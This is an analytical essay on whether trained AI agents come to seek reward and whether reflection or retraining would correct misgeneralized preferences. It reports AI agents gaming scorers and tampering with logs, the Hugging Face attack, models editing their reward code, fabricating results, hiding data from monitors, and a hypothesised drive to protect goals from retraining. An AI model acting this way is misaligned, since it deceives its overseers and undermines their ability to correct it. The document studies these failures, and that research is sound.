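### Evidence on tampering

An agent that games its score may not want the score itself. A robot that sweeps dirt under the rug raises its score without tampering with the camera or the log. It may want the score, it may want a floor that looks clean, or it may only have learned to sweep towards rugs. Under Turner's definition, an agent seeks reward only if it reliably chooses the reward when it can't both get the reward and finish the task.

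In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an early study of direct tampering in language models, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat, starting with flattery. They then gave the models a chance to rewrite the code that calculated their reward. The models did so in well under 1 percent of about 33,000 trials. The low rate fits Turner's prediction, but the few cases still matter because nobody had rewarded the models for editing that code. The models were also much less capable than today's.

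Recent models cheat often enough to distort tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take skilled people. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR's estimate for this OpenAI model was 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The higher estimate is far beyond the range where METR trusts the test. This shows a strong tendency to take shortcuts, but the model could have taken them out of a desire to finish the task or get a high score, or out of habit.

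METR has also collected 44 incidents from several developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents made up results, and some tried to hide what they had done. A collection of incidents can't show how common such behaviour is, and few of the categories of incident involve an agent's own reward.

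### Agents that studied their scorer

The most detailed evidence about motives comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI first reported that the agents had wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's automated scorer worked.

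In a summary with the same title, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes that within four hours the agents found a cheat that worked across the test. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it instead of doing the task, and even tried to tamper with logs.

These agents may not have valued their score in the way the score robot does. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) notes that some of the problems were impossible. An agent that wanted to complete its assignment, and could find no honest way to do it, might also turn to the scorer, since the scorer determined what counted as complete. A test score is also not necessarily a reward, because developers don't have to use it to update the model.

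Some of the agents' behaviour fits poorly with a desire for a high individual score. Mother Jones describes an agent that stalled at first. Others then seem to have persuaded it to run an experiment that would make it fail its own test. An agent that cared only about its own score would have refused. The agent in the report may have cared about the group's success, or it may have followed the group's instructions out of habit, as the game agent followed its partner to the wrong spheres.

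The investigators had to infer all this from an enormous record in a short time. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to one week of the agents' activity. The investigators relied on AI models to search the record, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called this analysis "very credulous" because the agents' own reasoning often influenced it. A model that accepts the agents' explanations too easily is a poor judge of their motives, but the days of work on the scorer are evidence regardless of the reasons the agents gave.

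METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and examine their training data. With that access, researchers could give agents a task they can solve honestly, but set the scorer to record a success for some agents and a failure for others whatever they do, and tell them so. An agent that cares about the task should do the work in both cases, while one that cares only about the recorded result has no reason to. If an agent ignored the task and studied the scorer even when nothing could change the result, it would have picked up an interest in scorers themselves, as a learned cue in its own right.

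## Whether reflection would pull the agent back

A capable agent could also use its world model to work out how its developers trained it, which cues it came to value, and what the developers had wanted it to value instead. Some people expect an agent with this knowledge to repair its own goals, but they do not always have the same repair in mind.

Suppose the algebra tutor learns that its training score came from thumbs-ups, that its developers wanted pupils to learn algebra, and that it has come to seek warm thanks. It could go back to the training criterion and work for thumbs-ups, but this would help its pupils little, since they also give thumbs-ups when it does their homework. It could adopt the intended goal and teach algebra even to pupils who never thank it. Or it could make its own values more consistent, perhaps by dropping whatever gets in the way of thanks.

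Human history is evidence about the first and last of these destinations. It is not direct evidence about the intended goal, because people have no designer's wishes to return to. Evolution selected for reproductive success without intending anything.

### Contraception and sugar

Many people understand natural selection and still use contraception. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than…*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that sperm and egg banks gave people a chance to have hundreds of offspring, but hardly anyone sought it.

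*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* argues that people judge a possible change to their values by the values they already have. Sex is pleasant because it used to lead to children, but that is a reason to give up contraception only for someone who already wants as many descendants as possible. Evolution gave most people neither that wish nor a wish to have it.

Yudkowsky also put the question to his followers on Twitter. For one dollar, a "shady superbeing" would arrange for a million children to be born next year, each with one of the respondent's chromosomes. More than 1,500 people answered, and 51.1 percent said yes. At a price of $10,000, the share fell to 30 percent. Since a child inherits 23 chromosomes from each parent, the offer equates to having about 43,000 children, not the 21,739 that the supplement gets by dividing a million by 46. The higher figure makes the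 refusals even more striking. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously. Some people may have refused because they distrusted the superbeing, and some may have accepted because they thought their genes would make the children healthier.

Yet people do overrule tastes that evolution gave them. Yudkowsky and Soares grant in a footnote that knowledge of nutrition sometimes changes what people eat, even against their cravings. The man who gorged on sweets until frosting tasted bad had been trying to lose weight, and other people cut down on sugar to protect their teeth or avoid diabetes. Good health usually also helps people have children, so we have to consider cases where it doesn't. A man who has had a vasectomy has the same medical reasons to eat less sugar as a man who wants six children. If he acts on them, he is serving something else he values without increasing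 his reproductive success.

Learning where his taste for sugar came from can still help him. If sugar tastes good because calories used to be scarce, and they no longer are, then sweetness is a poor guide to what his body needs, which matters to him because he cares about his health. So a desire's origin can be worth knowing even though, as the argument from contraception shows, it is no reason in itself to drop the desire.

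Reflection can also lead people towards a cue detached from what it once signalled. *IABIED Book Review* mentions that people who understand genetic fitness still eat sucralose, a sweetener without calories. Someone who chooses it to keep her weight down has reflected on her liking for sweetness, seen that it conflicts with another aim, and found a way to satisfy both. A tutor that wanted thanks but disliked misleading its pupils might likewise stop flattering them and write itself grateful messages in its notebook. Its pupils would be better off, but the tutor would still spend time on messages that signal nothing.

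### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described this kind of conflict in his 1971 article "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". People want things, such as a drink or a holiday, and they also want to have or lack certain desires. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of wanting to want to concentrate on one's work.

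Frankfurt compared two drug addicts who each want to take the drug and also want not to. The unwilling addict wants to act on her desire to abstain. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which desire he acts on. The wanton may reason well about how to get the drug, but he never asks whether he should be someone who acts on his desire for it. A very capable AI agent could be a wanton too. If the tutor planned its lessons skillfully but never considered whether thanks ought to guide them, more intelligence would only make it better at getting thanks.

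The tutor could disown its desire for thanks only if it had another value that the desire interferes with, such as wanting its pupils to understand. It would have to notice that easy exercises earn thanks without helping pupils understand, and to side with understanding. Then it would need some way to make itself act on that choice. Lecture notes from Pomona College explain that Frankfurt thought people exercise free will when they bring the desires that move them into line with the desires they want to be moved by. The unwilling addict has sided against his craving but cannot stop it from moving him. An unwilling tutor might sincerely tell its developers that it should stop flattering pupils, and then flatter the next one.

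The chatbots that recommend sleep when asked, but keep a deluded user talking, might be in this position. They might equally have learned which advice people approve of without wanting to follow it. They would give the same advice in both cases.

Frankfurt's account also does not guarantee that an agent will disown the desire its developers dislike. He later noted that second-order volitions need not express a moral view. If the tutor cares most about being thanked, it might decide to drop its habit of correcting mistakes, because corrections annoy pupils. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to lose good traits in a similar way. Their example is an AI that has an impulse to be curious but does not value being curious. It might notice that curiosity is a rough substitute for calculating what a piece of information is worth, and replace the impulse with the calculation. People tend to value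 curiosity for its own sake, so most would keep the impulse.

In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with a serial killer, who would probably become more dangerous if he became more intelligent and disciplined. They accept that wiser people may tend to settle inner conflicts in favour of kindness, but think this happens because those people already had kind impulses.

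### Why an agent would guard its goals

Once an agent has settled on a goal, it has a reason to keep it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives" and in a talk that year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). An agent that can rewrite itself evaluates a rewrite like any other action, by predicting the results and rating them by its present goal.

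Suppose the tutor values only warm thanks and expects to teach 1,000 more sessions. It predicts that pupils will thank it in 900 of them if it keeps this goal. It also predicts that if it switched to valuing pupils' understanding, they would learn far more but thank it in only 600. It keeps its goal because it gives the extra learning no weight. By the same reasoning, a tutor that valued understanding would refuse to switch to valuing thanks. An agent that reasons this way therefore keeps whichever goal it has when it becomes able to do so.

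Omohundro noted two exceptions. In the talk, he credited Carl Shulman with one from game theory, in which an agent deliberately gives itself a desire for revenge and reveals it to deter attackers. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he added that an agent may accept a changed goal if the alternative is worse, as when a defeated military system agrees to keep only some of its aims to avoid destruction. In both cases, the change still serves the goals the agent started with.

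Omohundro thought that agents would also protect their measures of success. A chess robot that wants to win games, rather than just have a high number in its register of wins, has a reason to keep the register accurate, because a false number may lead it to plan badly. For an agent like this, which resembles the floor robot, the drive to protect its goal should work against wireheading.

Contraception shows the limits of this protection. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* lists human behaviours that produce "counterfeit utility", including forged money, cheating in exams, paid product reviews and birth control, and cites Omohundro's 2008 paper for the idea. In each case someone gets the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. But birth control is counterfeit only by the standard of reproduction. A couple who want sex and no children are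 getting what they want, and have nothing to guard against. Similarly, a tutor that wants real gratitude would reject messages from scripted accounts as fakes, but it would go on setting exercises that are too easy, because the pupils who thank it for them are really grateful.

Yampolskiy doubts that even the protection against wireheading is secure, and calls the problem unsolved for self-improving agents above a certain level of ability. His historical examples come from Eurisko, a program Doug Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries in many fields. Eurisko could change its own rules and goals. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. It had come to rate making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and it avoided errors by doing nothing. Another time, a rule arose that searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list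 of rules that had proposed them, which soon gave it a very high rating. Lenat's solution was to keep the code that judged success where Eurisko could not modify it.

Eurisko shows that a system can become able to edit its goals before it can see why it should be careful. It is not a counterexample to Omohundro's argument, since there is no sign that it predicted the effects of a change and rated them by its old goal before making the change.

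The argument also depends on the agent having one consistent goal to protect. Omohundro expected capable agents to become consistent because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis will keep driving in circles and wasting fuel. But an agent can have competing values without having circular preferences like these. A tutor that wants both thanks and understanding has to decide how to weigh them before it can rate a possible rewrite. People also change values that seem fundamental. Yudkowsky and Soares mention people who once saw no reason to care about slavery and later came to think it mattered, and say that human values change in messier ways than standard decision theory allows. Omohundro's argument explains why an agent would keep a settled goal, but the outcome of reflection depends on how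 the goal becomes settled.

### Simplifying a jumble of values

In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed one way this could happen. He uses the term for an agent coming to treat its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Scientists did something similar with beliefs when they came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo's clearest moral example is utilitarianism, whose followers start with roughly the same intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare.

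Simplifying has a cost, because the broad value will disagree with some of the judgements it was supposed to summarize. Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and "conservatism", by which he means preserving the values and goals one already has. An invented example shows how much can depend on it. Suppose the tutor has four separate values, which are warm thanks, correct explanations, patience and pupils' understanding. It remembers 100 sessions and has judged each one good or bad. It then picks the scheme with the lowest cost,

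cost = number of values + k × number of old judgements reversed,

where k measures how conservative it is.

| Scheme | Values | Judgements reversed | Cost if k = 0.1 | Cost if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all four | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Understanding only | 1 | 10 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Thanks only | 1 | 8 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

With k = 0.5, the tutor leaves its values alone. With k = 0.1, it simplifies them to thanks alone, which turns a tutor with mixed motives into a caricature. But the margin is small. Suppose that in three more of these sessions, grateful pupils had learned nothing and the tutor had judged the session bad. The thanks-only scheme would then reverse 11 judgements, for a cost of 2.1, and the tutor would instead simplify its values to understanding, which would correct the crude cue.

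Ngo's own examples also include both good and bad outcomes. An AI that values emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might merge these into a goal of gaining influence over people. One that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to seek power over the world. But one that values obedience and human morality might combine them into a desire to do what people would have wanted under ideal conditions, which is close to the intended goal. He considers the result hard to predict or detect, and offers no experiment that shows an AI system combining its values in this way.

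Ngo also gives a reason to doubt that reflection would lead back to the training criterion. If an AI came to value high reward, that value would have no clear meaning once training stopped, just as "what evolution would have wanted" gives people no clear guidance about the future of humanity. He expects further simplification to favour values that still apply when nothing is scoring the agent. The tutor may be an exception if pupils can still press thumbs-up after its release, because it could keep seeking the presses even if they no longer changed anything.

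Simplification may not happen at all. Ngo points out that people have a strong urge to systematize their morality but rarely their taste in food. Someone can like olives, bread and ice cream without looking for a principle behind them. He suspects that AI systems will simplify less than people do, since artificial networks are less limited by capacity and data than human brains. For the same reason, he is sceptical that an AI would reduce everything it cares about to making one kind of tiny molecular shape, a scenario associated with Yudkowsky. Such a goal would look alien and undesirable to the earlier versions of the AI that would have to move towards it.

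Much of the simplifying might also happen without deliberation, because gradient descent tends to favour simple solutions. The developers might then have no record of the agent weighing one value against another.

### What language models know before they act

Unlike people, language models learn to predict a huge amount of human writing before their developers train them to act as assistants, and this gives some hope for the intended goal. By the time the assistant training starts, a model has concepts such as honesty, flattery and good teaching, and it can represent what its developers probably want. The later training can attach the model's motives to these concepts instead of building them entirely out of crude cues. If the model then examines its own conduct, it has human standards to judge it by. The tutor might recognize its easy exercises as pandering, as a good teacher would, and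 prefer not to teach that way.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* questions the prediction of alien motives on this ground. Its author was about to join Anthropic. If this objection is right, the contraception example is much weaker evidence for the prediction. As Pope pointed out, our ancestors had no concept of reproductive fitness while evolution was shaping their desires, so people's indifference to it does not show what would happen to an agent that understood the intended goal from the start.

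A model's answers about its own goals are hard to interpret. In the summer of 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares asked the free version of ChatGPT how it would like to be different. It said it would like a better memory of past conversations and a better sense of people's emotions, so that it could be more helpful. They asked for fun and gave the answer no weight, since language models will also claim to be hungry or to have met someone on holiday. This was a single answer, and a model that had only learned how a helpful assistant talks would have given it too.

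An experiment would be more informative if the model's answer had consequences. Researchers could train many copies of the tutor to seek thanks, show each copy its own sessions and pupils' test results, and let it choose the examples for training its successor. They would tell some copies that their score had come from thumbs-ups, tell others what the developers had intended, and tell the rest neither. The successors' lessons would show which goal the copies had chosen. The researchers would need many copies because Yudkowsky and Soares think that reflection may depend on accidents. They know several adults who trace their outlook to a thought they had on a particular day in early childhood, and who doubt that they would have had it later if they had been interrupted.

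In *If AIs are trained on human data…*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such training makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, but say that this "doesn't help much". They compare it to a million monkeys at typewriters, who are far more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet*, with typing errors corrected, than the complete works of Shakespeare, but will produce neither. They think human concepts may get mixed into an AI's drives without giving it the right goals. Another part of the supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, adds that an AI probably won't start to care about something just because its training text mentions it.

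Yudkowsky and Soares are right that knowing a concept differs from caring about it, as the score robot showed. Their comparison with monkeys is less convincing, because monkeys hit keys at random, whereas developers reward a model thousands of times for replies that fit concepts such as honesty and helpfulness. This does not guarantee that the model comes to care about those concepts, but it makes the outcome much less random. Their better argument is that an AI resolves its conflicts using whatever drives it has. If the tutor's wish to teach well is already strong, reflection may strengthen it further. If the wish is weak, knowing exactly what the developers wanted may only help the tutor describe its lessons in words they like.

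A model can also come to value something slightly different from the concept its developers had in mind. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* discusses an AI whose developers find the activity pattern that represents "human flourishing" in its network and make the AI value it. The post argues, much as Hibbard did, that such an AI would not trick itself into believing that people were flourishing. But it also asks how the developers know that the pattern represents flourishing rather than a person saying those words. If the tutor's concept of a pupil who understands were really the concept of a pupil who says "I understand", the tutor could examine its goals carefully, endorse them, and keep getting pupils to say the phrase.

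## Whether further training would correct the preference

Training can change a preference whether or not the agent approves of the change. If the tutor tries an exaggerated cue while it is still learning and gets less reward than it expected, the next update lowers the value it gives that cue. How far the correction goes depends on what the tutor tries, what the developers reward and when they stop training.

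### Seven disappointing tries

Suppose the tutor can end a session in one of two ways. It can set a hard problem and get ordinary thanks once the pupil has solved it. Or it can set easy exercises and celebrate every answer, which brings warmer thanks than any it met in earlier training. It values the first ending at 1 and the second, the exaggerated cue, at 2. The developers have now replaced thumbs-ups with a test that pupils take afterwards, and by this measure the hard problem earns 1 and the celebration earns 0. After each try, the tutor moves its value V towards the reward r:

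V ← V + 0.1(r − V).

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of 0, each try multiplies the celebration's value by 0.9.

| Tries | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the celebration | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.62 | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.18 | 1.06 | 0.96 |

The hard problem keeps its value of 1 because it earns the reward the tutor expects, so after seven tries the tutor prefers it. An agent that always picks its highest-valued option corrects this kind of mistake by acting on it, but here the tutor loses one point of reward on each try.

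But the correction stops early. Once the celebration's value falls below 1, the tutor stops choosing it and learns nothing more about it, so the value stays at 0.96 instead of falling to 0. If a later pupil is too tired for hard problems and the only alternative is a dull explanation worth 0.5, the tutor will stage the celebration again. The value would then take seven more tries to fall below 0.5.

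### Three ways the correction can fail

If the tutor never gets the chance to stage a celebration during training, its value stays at 2 however long training lasts. If the chance comes up in only one session out of 10,000, correction is slow, because seven tries take about 70,000 sessions.

Developers can train agents more often on situations where the cue and the intended goal lead to different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested a way to automate this, in which a second program picks the training levels where the agent has the most regret. Regret is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. An agent that runs to the corner of a maze instead of to the cheese has high regret when the two are far apart, so the program gives it more of those levels. In one version of the cheese maze, only 1 percent of the available levels separated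 the cheese from the corner. Agents trained on a random sample still learned the wrong goal, while every regret-based method avoided this. But the program can choose only levels that the level generator can produce, so it would not help with a cue that nobody had thought to include.

The correction also fails if the reward responds to the exaggerated cue. If the developers had kept thumbs-ups as the reward and a celebration earned 3 of them, its value would rise with each try, reaching 2.52 after seven and approaching 3. A better measure that the tutor can sometimes fool may weaken the preference without reversing it. If a celebration fools the measure 40 percent of the time, earning 3 when it does and 0 when it doesn't, it earns 1.2 on average. Its value then falls from 2 towards 1.2 but stays above that of the hard problem. With these numbers, the correction works only if the celebration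 fools the measure less than a third of the time.

Finally, the developers may have ended the training. The learning rate is then 0, so disappointing results no longer lower the celebration's value. A learning rate that shrinks too fast has a similar effect. If it starts at 0.1 and halves after every try, the value never falls below 1.6.

Removing a faulty reward does not undo the behaviour it reinforced, because the agent then gets no reward signal to correct that behaviour. OpenAI still had to give Codex written instructions not to mention goblins after removing the reward that favoured them.

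### What correction requires

After n tries, the value of the exaggerated cue is

V = r + (V₀ − r)(1 − α)ⁿ,

where V₀ is its starting value and α is the learning rate. Setting this equal to the value of the ordinary option, V₁, gives the conditions for correction.

1. The agent has to try the exaggerated cue, or something it treats as similar, while training is still changing its values.
2. On average, the cue has to earn less than V₁.
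3. The number of tries has to exceed ln[(V₀ − r)/(V₁ − r)] / −ln(1 − α), which is 6.6 in the example.

The formula assumes that the tutor stores a separate value for each ending, but a network calculates its values from shared parameters. Suppose the tutor's value function is w·x, where x is the warmth of the thanks, 1 for the hard problem and 2 for the celebration. However much training lowers w, the celebration's value stays twice that of the hard problem. If the training data contain both endings equally often, the best fit is w = 0.2, which gives them values of 0.2 and 0.4. Training has lowered both values, but the tutor still wrongly prefers the celebration.

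A curve such as 2x − x² can fit both results, giving 1 for the hard problem and 0 for the celebration. It also gives −3 for thanks with a warmth of 3, so a tutor that learned this curve would avoid even stronger cues it had never tried. Modern networks are flexible enough to learn such a curve, but they may fit the data in some other way. For example, if all the disappointing celebrations happened in sessions that ended with a test, the tutor might learn to avoid celebrations only when it expects a test.

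A model may also act to protect its goals from retraining, which would make any of these conditions harder to meet.

Even when correction works, it pulls the agent towards the training criterion, which may not match the intended goal. The forum discussion *one very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals* distinguishes an AI's distance from the training criterion from its distance from the intended goal, and further training directly narrows only the first. If the developers reward test scores, the tutor may stop celebrating easy answers and start drilling pupils on last year's test. That is probably better than doing their homework for them, but a pupil can pass such a test without understanding algebra.

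### Evolution's slow corrections

Natural selection also corrects preferences that lead to poor results, but it does so by changing which individuals have descendants. A person whose taste for sugar damages his health keeps that taste. Suppose 1 percent of a population carries a gene that weakens the taste, and carriers have 1 percent more offspring than everyone else. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 1 percent per generation, so carriers become the majority after about 460 generations. At 25 years per generation, that takes more than 11,000 years, and the food supply may have changed again by then.

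Gradient descent can correct the same network within a single training run. The essay *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* points out that gradient descent adjusts every weight in response to the training examples, whereas selection has to wait for a useful mutation. Developers can also train on cases where the intended goal and a tempting substitute call for different actions. The human taste for sugar is therefore weak evidence that a trained agent would keep a preference that hurt its performance for long, if developers were still training it on the cases where the preference did so.

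Evolution has two advantages over AI training. It never stops, and it selects directly on reproductive success, which organisms can't fake. Developers have to rely on tests, ratings or another model's judgement, all of which a capable agent may learn to game.

### Breeding for friendliness

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because developers can shape training deliberately. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he imagines people breeding humans for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). He thinks the resulting people would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across today's range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it would plausibly break down only when the people it produced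 were far more capable than humans today.

Christiano's argument depends on continuous supervision. Yudkowsky expects alignment methods to face a drastic change when an AI goes from low to high intelligence. Christiano replies that no foreseeable way of building AI requires such a jump, since developers can keep training a system as it gradually becomes more intelligent. If each new version of the tutor can obtain thanks only slightly warmer than the last one could, its developers have a chance to correct each new preference before a later version can obtain even warmer thanks.

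Christiano still thinks there is probably no reward function that people could build and would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimize as hard as possible. He is most hopeful about rewards that become smarter along with the agent. He also says he mostly states his list of disagreements without argument, so the breeding example is a considered judgement, not a demonstration.

Dogs are the obvious real case. According to *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, they have lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves and respond strongly to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. But the essay also raises the possibility that superintelligent dogs might replace humans with ideal owners who love them and play with them more than any real person could. Such an owner would be an exaggerated cue. Breeding has made dogs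 friendly to their actual owners, but no breeder has ever tested how dogs would behave if they could create better ones.

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy makes two objections in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*. The first is that people in a breeding programme might learn to game the measures of friendliness. This is the problem of a reward that responds to the wrong thing. The second is that friendly humans already exist, so breeders would be selecting for something familiar, whereas nobody has an aligned superhuman AI to start from. This objection is weaker in the tutor's case, because language models already have a concept of good teaching.

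Defenders of the comparison with evolution add that selection controls only what the selector can detect. A tiger's orange coat is conspicuous to people, but its prey have trouble telling orange from green, so tigers faced little selection pressure to be green. Breeders who selected pugs for flat faces also got breathing problems they did not want. One participant in that debate answered that developers can specify billions of examples of what a network should do, far more than any breeder could. He also argued that networks tend to learn simple patterns, so the result of training is not a random choice among all the systems that would fit the data. But he accepted that developers might choose the wrong data. A bias towards simplicity doesn't help if "make the pupil say thank you" is simpler than "help the pupil understand".

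Breeding is a more useful comparison than evolution, because developers choose what to select for and can change that choice. *The Selfish Machine* makes the related argument that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it, and treats AI development as a kind of domestication. Developers may still not notice an exaggerated preference in time. A tutor that gives seven bad sessions before training corrects it does little harm. But Kosoy points out that an AI might first behave differently when the consequences are irreversible, and an update afterwards would come too late.

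### Too little updating and too much

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, describes a tension between stopping training too early and continuing it too long. He considers a future AI that works somewhat like a human brain, with two learning processes. One updates beliefs but not desires, as when someone learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other, which Byrnes calls "sculpting", updates desires in response to reward, as when someone enjoys a new activity and wants to do it again.

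Byrnes understands goal misgeneralization as the result of too little sculpting, which leaves wrong desires in place. Too much sculpting fits the agent's desires ever more closely to the reward function, including its mistakes. For example, if the reward includes positive feedback from people, the agent might learn to force people to give that feedback. Byrnes includes wireheading among these failures.

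The update rule from the tutor example can corrupt the tutor's preferences as well as correct them. Suppose the tutor starts with a value of 0 for editing the log that records its reward, and that each edit gives a reward of 10. After one try the value is 1, equal to the value of the hard problem, and after a second it is 1.9, which makes editing the log the tutor's preferred option. By comparison, correcting the exaggerated cue takes seven tries. With a starting value of 0, the tutor might first edit the log only by accident, so preventing that first try is much easier than correcting the habit while edits are still rewarded.

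Byrnes doubts that there has to be a right moment to stop training, after it has removed the bad preferences and before the agent has learned to exploit the reward. He expects an AI to learn not to get caught misleading people before it learns not to mislead them, because people show annoyance when they catch it. In that case the agent has the wrong desire from the start, and stopping early would preserve it.

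A more selective approach would stop some updates and allow others. Byrnes thinks human compassion works this way. People learn it from experiences with others who are present, but do not unlearn it whenever someone is absent and can't object. He suggests that the brain updates its model of other people's feelings mainly when the senses detect a person, and otherwise uses what it has already learned. This is a hypothesis, and he offers no working AI design based on it.

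A selective rule might update the tutor only after a teacher had examined the pupil's work in person. Thumbs-ups from unsupervised sessions would then not affect what the tutor valued. This would block one route to a preference for easy thanks, but it would also prevent bad results in unsupervised sessions from correcting an exaggerated preference the tutor already had.

Limiting updates may also make what the agent ends up wanting depend on which desires it happened to acquire first. Byrnes sees a bigger problem in the agent applying a fixed desire to situations that its concepts do not fit. A person who wonders whether some strange future counts as "human flourishing" can keep consulting his own moral reactions, but an AI that had learned only a pattern of associations with the phrase might extend it in ways people would find badly wrong. A commenter on the post disagreed, noting that current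 language models already reason about unfamiliar moral cases using intuitions from their training. He also thought people learn more of their morality from culture than Byrnes allows.

Another commenter observed that the terms suggest a safe middle between the two dangers, although an agent can suffer from both at once. The tutor could have learned to exploit its test while keeping an exaggerated preference that the test never exposed. Byrnes gives his own wish to visit Paris, where he has never been, as an example of a desire that training on behaviour might not reach. An agent could similarly want something long before it had any chance to pursue it, and until then the developers would have no action to correct.

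### Retraining language models

The most direct evidence comes from attempts to retrain models that misbehave. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to train ten failures out of small open models, most with two to four billion parameters. The failures included deception, agreeing with a user's false belief, and exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wanted. For each failure, five agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and built on one another's results for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes to train the model on one graphics processor.

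The researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covered:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents optimized the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method that made no progress on any one of them scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

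Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents found methods that reduced all ten failures, closing 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For deception, the agents averaged 85 percent over several runs, compared with 20 percent for proposals from six experienced human researchers, who could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best scores are somewhat inflated, since each is the highest of roughly 150 noisy results. More convincingly, the top method also beat the untrained model for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

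Chen and colleagues also found that the results of optimizing a single benchmark did not generalize. This supports the idea that correcting a failure requires varied examples of it. If the tutor's developers penalized only one kind of celebration, they might remove that habit but leave the preference for being thanked.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65 percent of the gap on these ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model. So a weaker model can help correct a stronger one, at least where it has a score to improve.

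A monitor confirmed that the agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a higher score by chance. Some agents tried to hide training data that imitated the benchmarks. None of these attempts became a reported method, but they show how an automated trainer can start trying to raise the score that measures correction instead of correcting the model.

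These results are strong evidence that developers can reduce a failure they have identified and can measure. They are weaker evidence that training would correct a preference for exaggerated cues. The sycophancy tests measured whether a model gave in to a user's belief, not whether it would give up other work to find a more admiring user. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains survived extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could reward the old behaviour again.

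Earlier training can also affect how a model behaves after correction. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gave some models extra text about well-behaved AI while they were first learning to predict language, then gave all the models the same further training. This reduced misalignment in the worst models, but those given the extra text still behaved better than the others. The update rule would produce the same pattern. If two agents start with values of 2 and 4 for a cue that earns 0, seven tries bring them down to 0.96 and 1.91, so only the second agent still prefers the cue to an ordinary option worth 1.

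Correction in one setting can even cause harm in another. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) trained models on examples of behaviour that was appropriate in its original setting, then tested them where the same behaviour was wrong. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4 percent to 29.2–51.1 percent in tests on gender equality, and from at most 2.4 percent to 11.9–31.2 percent in tests on privacy. Similarly, if the tutor's developers taught it to withhold praise until a pupil had solved a hard problem, it might also withhold encouragement from an adult in distress.
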